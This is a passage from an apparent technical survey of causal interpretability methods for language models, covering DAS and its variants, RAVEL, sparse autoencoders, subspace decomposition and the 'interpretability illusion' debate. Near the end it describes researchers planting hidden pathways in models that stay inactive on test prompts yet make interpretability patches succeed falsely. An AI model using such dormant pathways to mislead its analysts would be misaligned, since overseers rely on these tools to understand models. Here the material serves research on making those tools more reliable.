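and the output is "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8. Take $(0, 1)$ as the base input and $(1, 1)$ as the source. If the experimenter swaps in the source's value for the first variable, both variables are true, so the network should output "true". Patching the first hidden unit gives $(0.60, 0.94)$. These add up to 1.54, so the output is still "false" and the hypothesis looks wrong. But patching along the direction $(0.94, 0.34)$ gives $(0.60, 1.28)$, which adds up to 1.88, and the output is "true". The network does represent the two inputs separately, along axes rotated by 20 degrees from its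 hidden units.

DAS searches for such a rotation. For the locations of landmarks, it would work as follows:

1. The experimenter states the hypothesis: the model gets from the landmark to a variable, its city, and from the city to the answer. If the city variable takes its value from a Colosseum prompt, the model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".
2. The experimenter chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$.
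3. DAS multiplies the hidden states from the base and source prompts by a rotation matrix, which is random at first.
4. It replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the model.
5. The loss is $-\log p(\text{Rome})$. It is 3.9 when "Rome" has a probability of 0.02 and 0.7 when the probability is 0.5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to lower the loss, while the model's own weights stay fixed.
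6. After training on many pairs, the experimenter fixes the rotation and measures interchange accuracy on held-out prompts.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks that receive two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or neither does. In a layer with 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for the two hypothesised variables ("the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches") with an interchange accuracy of up to 100%, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons. Forcing the learned rotation onto the nearest set of neurons gave 73%, so the variables were spread over several neurons. However, these accuracies are for the pairs used in training, and DAS can succeed by accident when a network is very wide.

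### How many dimensions the subspace needs

If $k$ is too small, the patch leaves part of the base's value in place. For example, some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Suppose the base and source days are a quarter turn apart, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Patching only the first coordinate gives $(0, 0)$, the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day.

If $k$ is too large, the patch also transfers other information. Huang and colleagues varied the size of the subspace from about 1% to 50% of the available dimensions. Larger subspaces were generally better at changing the target attribute, such as a city's country, but they also changed other attributes more often.

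In the original method, the only way to find the best $k$ is to repeat the search with different values. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, point out that a state with 1,024 coordinates would in principle need 1,024 searches, and that trying only a few sizes could miss the right one. Their Boundless DAS learns the size together with the rotation. Gradient descent cannot adjust a whole number directly, because a tiny change to the rotation's settings never turns 10 dimensions into 11. Boundless DAS therefore uses a boundary $b$ that can take any value. For a single variable that occupies the first coordinates after the rotation, the share of coordinate $i$ that comes from the source is approximately

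$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(i - b)/\beta}},$$

and the remaining $1 - m_i$ comes from the base. The temperature $\beta$ sets how gradual the boundary is. With $b = 10$ and $\beta = 5$, the source supplies 73% of coordinate 5 and 27% of coordinate 15, so moving the boundary slightly changes many coordinates a little. Training gradually lowers $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the source supplies more than 99.99% of coordinate 5 and less than 0.01% of coordinate 15. For the final evaluation, each share is rounded to 0 or 1.

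Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of determining whether a price lay between two bounds. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The hypothesis that it compares the price with each bound separately reached an interchange accuracy at least that high at some locations in the model. Two other hypotheses, including that it computes the midpoint of the bounds, peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. Researchers can therefore use Boundless DAS to distinguish good hypotheses from bad ones in a fairly large model, though this task does not involve remembered facts.

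Wu and colleagues' loss depends only on whether the model produces the predicted answer. It doesn't penalize changes to other attributes, so learning the boundary protects better against a subspace that is too small than against one that is too large.

### Changing the country but not the language

A subspace can pass the DAS test by carrying the subject's identity. Geiger and colleagues found an example in a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace in layer 9 seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with 100% interchange accuracy. But when they searched within that subspace, they found a smaller part that carried the identity of the first word, with 97% to 98% accuracy. The subspace encoded the two words, and later layers could compute the relation between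 them.

If a subspace carries "Colosseum", patching it produces "Rome" as reliably as if it carried "Rome", because later layers can look up the landmark's city. Patching a subspace for a city's country should therefore also leave the model's answer about the city's language unchanged.

RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, scores both requirements. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has at least four attributes. For cities, they are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The cause score is the share of patches after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute. The isolate score is the share of patches after which it still gives the base's value for another attribute, averaged over the other attributes. The disentangle score is the average of the two:

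$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolate}).$$

A patch can get a disentangle score of about 50% without separating the target attribute from the others. When the two cities differ in the target attribute, a patch that does nothing gets nearly 100% for isolation and close to 0% for cause, and a patch that swaps the cities completely gets the reverse.

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B, patching the residual stream at the last token of the subject:

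- Principal component analysis finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, and a linear classifier then selects the components that help it predict the attribute.
- A sparse autoencoder learns a larger set of directions from unlabelled text, and a classifier again selects among them.
- An adversarial probe finds the subspace whose removal does most to stop a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.
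- A coordinate mask learns which individual coordinates of the residual stream to swap.
- DAS learns a rotation, as described above.

They also trained multi-task versions of the mask and DAS, adding a loss term that penalizes any change the patch makes to answers about other attributes. The table gives the results in percent. The first two columns are disentangle scores averaged over all five types of subject, and the last two are for cities not used in training.

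| Method | New subjects | New wordings | Cities: cause | Cities: isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 | | |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Coordinate mask | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
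| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

DAS was the best of these methods at changing the target attribute of a new city, but it also changed the other attributes nearly half of the time. Patching its subspace for the country usually changed other answers too, with scores of 83.8% for cause and only 30.1% for isolation. Multi-task training raised isolation to 82.7% but lowered cause to 65.6%. Training only on the target fact is therefore likely to produce a subspace that carries much more than that fact.

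Country and language remained entangled even with multi-task training, as did latitude and longitude, whereas language and continent could be separated. All five methods that learned from labels separated the entangled pairs poorly, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how Llama 2 represents cities. Scores also depended on the layer. For country, the isolate score of multi-task DAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the disentangle score was highest.

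RAVEL's two kinds of held-out data also help to separate an attribute from the identity of the subject. Linear probes on layer 7 predicted a city's latitude with 100% accuracy when only the wording was new, but with 18% accuracy when the city was new. For a city's country, the accuracies were 100% and 78%. With familiar cities, a probe can succeed by memorising each city's latitude, even if no direction represents latitude in general. Success with new wordings is therefore weak evidence that a subspace carries the attribute itself.

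### Comparisons since RAVEL

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tasks, models and prompt pairs for comparing methods, which includes part of RAVEL. One half scores methods for finding circuits, and the other uses interchange accuracy to score methods for finding variables, such as a city's country. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. One team entered two extensions of DAS that add a non-linear function to the rotated coordinates during training. The simpler extension uses only tanh, which maps each number to between −1 and 1, and the other adds a small MLP.

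The table shows interchange accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. For coordinates, principal components and sparse autoencoder features, a mask trained on labelled pairs determined which ones were swapped.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
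| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Coordinates | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with an MLP | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

The methods ranked much as they did in 2024. DAS again did better than the methods that only choose among ready-made directions, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain coordinates. Results on Gemma 2 2B were similar. But even at the best layer, ordinary DAS failed on about a third of the country patches in Llama.

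The non-linear extensions raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but it is unclear whether they found something the model represents. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function may be able to find any variable, including one that the model doesn't represent. For example, the function itself could learn which country each city belongs to. The simpler extension did about as well as the one with an MLP, so the gain doesn't depend on the most flexible version. Arad and colleagues still call for more controls.

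Average accuracy can also hide where a subspace works. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained multi-task DAS to find a subspace for language in Llama 3.1 8B, but the subspace had an interchange accuracy of only 14.3% on held-out data. They then built a graph of the prompts, connecting two prompts if patching worked in both directions, and found about 10% of the possible connections. The prompts split into a group of English-speaking cities, a group of Spanish-speaking cities, and a remainder. Accuracy was about 98% within each of the two city groups, while patching almost never worked in the remainder.

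Even the 98% overstates how well the patch works. If both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is "English" before and after the patch, so the patch can succeed without transferring anything. Li and colleagues conclude that multi-task training had isolated the language only by discarding most of the information about it. Results from 2024 had already suggested this, since the language subspace from multi-task DAS scored 90.3% for isolation but only 20.0% for cause with new wordings. To test one fact, an experimenter should therefore check the result for that subject, paired with sources that have different answers, rather than rely on an average.

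### Sparse autoencoders

DAS can find only variables that the experimenter has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no hypothesis in advance, because the experimenter looks for the fact among its directions afterwards. It first turns a hidden state $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\big), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2 .$$

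The rows of $W_1$ read the features, and the columns of $W_2$ write them back. Training minimises the distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of the activations to zero. Suppose three features write the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Activations of 2, 0 and 0 would rebuild the hidden state $(2, 0)$, and so would activations of 3, 1 and 1. The sums are 2 and 5, so training favours the solution with one active feature.

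Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of subject. To patch a fact, the experimenter swaps the chosen features' activations and rebuilds the hidden state. Rebuilding changes the state even if no feature is swapped, because an autoencoder, unlike a rotation, never reproduces it exactly. A larger reconstruction error makes the result weaker evidence about the original model.

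In the RAVEL results for cities, the autoencoder features had a high isolate score and a low cause score, so swapping them usually changed too little. The classifier may have chosen features that predict the attribute but have little effect on the answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mueller and colleagues chose features by their effect on the answer and still found them no better than coordinates. The training objective may also be a cause, since autoencoders are trained only to rebuild the hidden state accurately with few active features, which does not require separate features for a city's country, language and continent. These results are for particular autoencoders, though Mueller and colleagues used large, publicly available ones. Autoencoders may still be useful for discovering what a hidden state contains when there is no hypothesis to test.

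### Splitting the whole space into subspaces

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposed neighbor distance minimization, another method that needs no labels. It divides the entire residual stream at one layer into orthogonal subspaces. The method relies on many features being mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "under". A model can store such alternatives in superposition within one subspace, but it needs separate subspaces for features that often occur together.

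Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state represents the landmark's city and another its century, with ten possible values each. In a sample of 50 states, nearly every state will share its city value with another, so its distance to the nearest neighbour along that coordinate is zero. Rotating the axes by 30 degrees mixes city and century in each new coordinate, which can then take up to 100 different values. Exact matches become less common, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour grows. The correct axes are therefore the ones that make this average smallest.

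The method learns a rotation that minimises this distance in every subspace. It starts with small subspaces of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about another. If two subspaces share too much information, the method merges them and continues training. This determines the number and sizes of the subspaces without a causal model.

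Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 small, using two tasks whose circuits other researchers had described. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes a range of years with a later year. For each of five pieces of information, such as the position of the repeated name, they patched one subspace at a time from a prompt where that information differed. They calculated the Gini coefficient of the effects, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the total effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory.

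The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by grouping sparse autoencoder features, at most 0.38 for principal components and 0.21 for random subspaces. The repeated name itself was less concentrated, with a coefficient of 0.50 before any adjustment for the subspaces' sizes, while the grouped autoencoder features reached 0.74. Huang and Hahn reported results for the best training settings, which they chose using these same tests, so the average is probably somewhat too high.

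The subspaces often carried recognisable information. For the word "a" in one sentence, four subspaces after layer 4 carried the current word, its position in the text, the previous word and the topic of the passage. These roles were mostly the same in other sentences. None of the four corresponds to a single fact.

A second experiment is closer to factual recall. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B prompts that state a falsehood, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and later repeat the sentence without its last word. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from memory. To disrupt recall, they took activations from a prompt with an invented name in both sentences, since the model has no fact to recall about that person but can still copy the answer. To disrupt copying, they used a prompt with the invented name only in the first sentence.

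At layer 11, Qwen normally copied the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace with activations from the first kind of prompt raised this to 100%, the same result as patching all 1,536 dimensions. Patching the same subspace with activations from the second kind of prompt left the rate of remembered answers unchanged. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. In Gemma, some subspaces also strongly affected one process and barely affected the other.

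This is fairly good evidence that the model carries remembered facts and facts read from the prompt in partly separate subspaces. Huang and Hahn advise caution because nobody has worked out the circuits involved. The 256-dimensional subspace presumably carries remembered information about many people, so finding it does not locate the fact about Planck. The method also never starts with subspaces smaller than 32 dimensions, which may be too coarse for a variable with only a few values. The method could still be a useful first step before using DAS to search for a particular attribute inside the subspace.

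### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what labels are available and what kind of claim the experimenter wants to make. Huang and colleagues reported the times in the table for Llama 2 7B on a single graphics card.

| Method | What the experimenter supplies | Cost | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two activations | One pair of prompts | Two runs of the model | Everything that differs between the two prompts at that point |
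| Coordinate mask | Pairs with predicted answers | 35 seconds per 1,000 pairs | An attribute, if single coordinates carry it |
| DAS | Pairs with predicted answers, and $k$ | 50 seconds per 1,000 pairs for 128 directions | An attribute, often mixed with others |
| Boundless DAS | Pairs with predicted answers | A full rotation, with 16.8 million numbers for 4,096 coordinates | As for DAS |
| Multi-task DAS | As for DAS, plus questions about other attributes | As for DAS, but with more pairs | An attribute, separated from those others |
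| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled text, then labels to choose features | 100 seconds per pass through 100,000 saved states | Separate features, which may not match the attribute |
| Neighbor distance minimization | Unlabelled text | A full rotation and repeated neighbour searches | Broad kinds of information, such as position or topic |

The amount of labelled data needed varies a lot. On a multiple-choice task with four answer letters and only about 110 training examples, DAS reached an average interchange accuracy of 94% for the answer in Llama 3.1 8B. It did much worse on the benchmark's RAVEL data, which has 100,000 training examples. A hundred pairs would probably not be enough for a fact such as which city a landmark is in, where there are hundreds of possible answers.

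For methods that use labelled pairs, the choice of pairs largely determines whether the result describes a relation or an attribute. Pairs that keep the Eiffel Tower as the subject but change the question from its city to its designer direct the search towards a subspace that carries the relation. To search for a subspace that carries the city, the pairs need to keep the question the same and change the landmark. If every pair involves the Eiffel Tower, the search can easily pick out the tower's identity instead of a single fact about it.

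It is better to train multi-task DAS on other landmarks, with every Eiffel Tower prompt left out. The experimenter then patches the learned subspace from an Eiffel Tower prompt into prompts about the Colosseum. If the model then places the Colosseum in Paris but still correctly says when it was built, the subspace carries the city for landmarks in general, and the position of the Eiffel Tower's hidden state within it encodes the fact that the tower is in Paris.

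## Checking that the model really uses the subspace

Patching a learned subspace can make the model place the Colosseum in Paris even if the model doesn't keep a landmark's city in that subspace. DAS looks only for a subspace that changes the answer when patched, and some of the subspaces it finds have little or no influence on the answer in an ordinary run.

### How a patch can succeed on an unused direction

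Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a network with three hidden units. The network multiplies its input, a single number, by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the units' activations. It then multiplies the activations by the output weights (0, 2, 1) and adds up the results. An input of 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and the output $0 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The network copies its input, and only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit receives the input but has an output weight of 0, while the second could affect the output but its activation is always 0.

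Take 5 as the source and 1 as the base. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives an output of 5, even though it does not change the third unit. The projections of the source and the base on $v$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. They differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$.

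The patch works because $v$ combines the first two units. The two inputs differ in the first unit, so patching along $v$ changes that unit and moves the second by the same amount, to a value it never has in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if changing the activation along it never changes the output. They call a direction dormant if replacing its value with one from another real input makes almost no difference, although some other value would. Here the first unit is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching both units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so replacing more of the activation has less effect than patching along $v$ alone.

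An equal mixture of the two directions works best. If $v$ is at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected direction, the patch moves the activation along the dormant direction by $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$ times the difference between source and base. This factor is largest at 45 degrees, where it is one half.

MLP layers in language models have many disconnected directions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer and 768 coordinates in the residual stream, so the layer's second matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activations, its nullspace, to zero. The matrix can also write any direction in the residual stream, including one that later components read, so a suitable dormant direction usually exists. For these to combine into a misleading direction, the two prompts' activations must also differ in the nullspace. Makelov and colleagues found that the geometry of the activations going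 into the neurons predicted their geometry in the nullspace well, with an $r^2$ of about 0.8 or more in every layer except the first. They therefore expect a misleading direction in every MLP layer between a component that writes a feature and a component that reads it.

### An unused direction and a used one in GPT-2

They found such a direction in GPT-2 small, using the sentence about Mary and John's trip to the store. The model should complete it with "Mary", because the second clause already names John as the giver. According to earlier work on this circuit, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and write this to the residual stream at the last token. Other heads, called name movers, read it there and copy the other name. The three main name movers are in layers 9 and 10. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and contributes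 very little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the name's position among the neurons of this MLP layer, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched from the same sentence with the two names swapped in the first clause, so a successful patch makes the model prefer "John". The table gives the fractional decrease in the logit difference, which is above 100% when the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary".

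| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The nullspace part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Replacing the whole layer's activation even makes the model slightly more confident of "Mary". Along the direction that the name movers read, the layer's output differs little between the two orders in normal runs, but after the patch the difference is large and reversed.

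One dimension might be too few to capture what the layer represents, so the researchers repeated the search with 100 dimensions. The decrease was then 62% in the MLP layer. The decrease fell to 17% when they split each of the 100 directions into its nullspace part and the rest, and patched the two sets of parts as separate dimensions. In the residual stream, the same split raised the decrease from 190% to 200%.

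The residual stream has no exact nullspace, because every direction affects some later component. Makelov and colleagues instead defined the nullspace as the directions that don't affect where the three name mover heads attend. Those heads' attention depends on only 192 of the 768 dimensions, but 91% of the length of the direction found by DAS lay within those 192, compared with about half for a random direction.

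The researchers also identified which components write to the residual stream direction and which read from it. They took the dot product of the direction with the output of every attention head and MLP layer, and found that only the four heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote different amounts for the two orders. To find what the name movers read, they computed the direction in which a small change to the residual stream most shifts these heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the direction found by DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along this computed direction gave a decrease of 111.5%, although no one had trained it to change the model's answers. Identifying the components that write and read the direction is much better evidence that the model uses it than the successful patch alone.

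Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream. Everything earlier layers have added at a token passes through it, so none of it can bypass the patch at that position.

### Misleading directions for facts, and what they imply for editing

The same thing happens with facts. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT2-XL recalls, covering eight relations, and patched from the last token of one subject to the last token of the other. DAS found directions among the neurons of single MLP layers that, when patched, often made the model give the other subject's answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the nullspace part of each direction, and replacing all of the layer's neuron activations barely changed the logit difference.

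Recall seems to involve several layers, so a layer may play a part even if the effect of the whole layer is negligible. But if a direction within the layer has a far larger effect than the whole layer, that effect cannot reflect what the layer normally contributes.

Makelov and colleagues also worked out how closely such patches match rank-one edits such as ROME. An edit of this kind changes the matrix $W$, which maps the layer's neuron activations $x$ to its output, to $W + ab^{\top}$. This adds the term $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the output, where $a$ is what the edit writes and $b$ determines which activations trigger it. Now consider an intervention that leaves $W$ alone and changes the activations to

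$$x - (v \cdot x)\,v,$$

where $v$ may have any length. The output then gains $-(v \cdot x)\,Wv$. The two changes match if $Wv$ points along $a$ and $-v \cdot x$ rises and falls with $b \cdot x$. The solution has the form

$$v = \alpha W^{+}a + u,$$

where $W^{+}a$ is a combination of neurons that makes the layer write $a$, $\alpha$ is a number and $u$ lies in the nullspace. Since $u$ has no effect on what the layer writes, it is free to make $v$ respond to the same activations as $b$.

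Makelov and colleagues found that this intervention closely approximated ROME in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. Without $u$, every rewrite score was below 0.001.

Conversely, every patch along one direction has a matching rank-one edit. In the three-unit network, the patch raised the output from 1 to 5 when the activations were (1, 0, 1). Adding (2, 0, 2) to the output weights does the same, because the new weights (2, 2, 3) give $2 + 0 + 3 = 5$. Unlike the patch, the edit is permanent, so an input of 2 now gives 10. In GPT2-XL, however, edits built from the fact patches changed the model's answers about as often as the patches did.

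This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. The edit needs only a layer in the right part of the model, with suitable disconnected and dormant directions. Using a dormant pathway is fine for an edit because, unlike a patch used to locate a fact, an edit is supposed to change the model.

### The case against calling it an illusion

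Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the team that developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common but regard them as discoveries about how networks represent information.

They point out that removing the nullspace part can make a genuine direction fail the test. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a nullspace part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore counts the third unit's direction as an illusion, even though that unit alone produces the network's output.

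The example depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to length 1 before patching, as Makelov and colleagues do. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss, and the output is 5 again. The output is also 5 for the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because only one direction in this network affects the output and every remainder points along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the genuine direction's output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, since both fail without rescaling and both pass with it.

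The more general argument doesn't depend on rescaling. Earlier layers determine how activations vary from prompt to prompt, while the next matrix determines which of these variations affect later layers. The variations have no reason to avoid the nullspace, so we should expect a faithful representation to lie partly in it, and a large nullspace part is not suspicious in itself. Measurements from GPT-2 small support this. A random direction among its MLP neurons has about 87% of its length in the nullspace, while the direction that Makelov and colleagues found has only about 65%.

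Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 too weak. The MLP direction had an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, while the model gets 91.6% of the original prompts right. In their own work on Alpaca, they had seen accuracies of around 85%, so they conclude that the GPT-2 search found nothing. The counterargument is that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one of them can matter without changing the answer alone. The objection is also weaker for the factual patches, which often did change the answer.

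Their last argument is that one network can have several correct descriptions. The calculation $x - x + x$ copies $x$, and either of the positive terms could be called the copy. Makelov and colleagues concede this for their own example. If we rotate the axes so that $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes one of them, the activation along it is $x/\sqrt{2}$ and its output weight is $\sqrt{2}$, so the direction that looked misleading now carries $x$ to the output. The other two axes can be chosen so that one is disconnected and the other dormant. Makelov and colleagues argue that in a real model, a rotation like this would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and there is good evidence that different components have different functions.

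Researchers still disagree about whether the MLP in layer 8 contains a real representation of the name's position whose effect another part of the layer normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely. Such directions appear even when the layer has random weights, and their theory predicts one in every MLP layer between the two groups of heads. It would be surprising if all of those layers contained strong signals that cancelled almost exactly. Their view seems more plausible, but the disagreement matters less for locating a fact, because if two signals in a layer cancel, the layer still adds nothing to the answer in a normal run. Patching the whole layer will show this whichever view is right.

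### Flexible maps can fit any hypothesis

In causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same results as the matching interventions on the algorithm. The theory allows any reversible map between hidden states and the algorithm's variables, but DAS uses only rotations. A non-linear map might find facts that a rotation misses.

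However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network implements any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that some hidden state produces each possible output. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can identify the prompts that produced two hidden states, compute what the hypothesis predicts for them, and output a hidden state that gives that answer. The map then does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the model.

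This also happens in practice. On the task about Mary and John, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even in language models with random weights. They also worked in the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment on matching pairs of objects with non-linear maps, accuracy was above 80% even in untrained networks. The differences between layers that DAS had found also disappeared.

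Linear maps may miss information that the model encodes non-linearly, but unrestricted maps succeed whatever the model encodes. The complexity of the map needed does provide some information, since simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as language models trained for longer. But no one has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a given accuracy. The gains from the non-linear extensions of DAS on facts about cities are therefore hard to interpret without the same experiment on an untrained model.

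### Patched states that the model never produces

Patches often create states that no real input would produce. In the three-unit network, every real input gives activations of the form $(x, 0, x)$, but the misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1). As another example, suppose a model's hidden states for one kind of prompt fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), patching the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

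Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that enough patches will produce a state that doesn't occur naturally, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates. They also measured the effect in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of prompts, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. With each method, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other.

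Grant and colleagues call the divergence between patched and natural states harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway the model does not normally use or changes behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't detect. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A patch that uses an unnatural pathway can still show that an experimenter can control the answer, but it does not show how the model normally finds it. They also added a training penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy.

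Distance from natural states is nevertheless a poor test by itself. In the three-unit network, the misleading patch ends up at (3, 2, 1), 2.45 from the line of natural states, while the genuine patch ends up at (1, 0, 5), 2.83 from it. The genuine patch is farther away mainly because it leaves the first unit at its old value, which has no effect on the output.

Liu and Chen found the same pattern in language models. They planted extra pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest version, a new unit fires only if the activation along some direction exceeds its highest value on any test prompt. The unit then pushes the model towards one answer. None of the pathways fire on the test prompts, so the model behaves as before. An experimenter can switch the pathways off after a patch to see whether the patch still works.

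On a task about choosing "he" or "she", some patches succeeded only because of a planted pathway. These patches were farther from the nearest natural state than genuine successes in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

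They got better results by examining what happens after the patch. Their test limits each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The test gave the false success the higher score in 82% to 100% of comparisons when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, this fell to 39% to 70% in the three larger models. More elaborate versions did better in some models, but not reliably in all.

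DAS often relied on the planted pathways. When the researchers trained DAS with pathways present that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples.

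Planted pathways show that DAS can be fooled, but not how often this happens in practice. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods, including DAS, depended on activations outside the neurons' normal range. The exception was a deliberately difficult search that barred DAS from using the direction it had found before or the directions of greatest variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of that search's successes on verbs depended on out-of-range activations. These results are fairly reassuring for ordinary searches, but the test detected at most 2.6% of false successes from planted pathways that kept every neuron in range, and none of the tasks involved recalling facts.

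### Linear maps can join unrelated features

A subspace can be misleading even without a nullspace or a dormant direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a rule that no competent model of English would follow: use a singular verb after a man and a plural one after a woman, so that "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". A model represents the subject's gender, which it needs to choose pronouns, and has a direction that influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. If a map joins the two, patching in another subject's gender changes the verb, although gender doesn't influence verbs in the model itself. They call the result a parasite feature.

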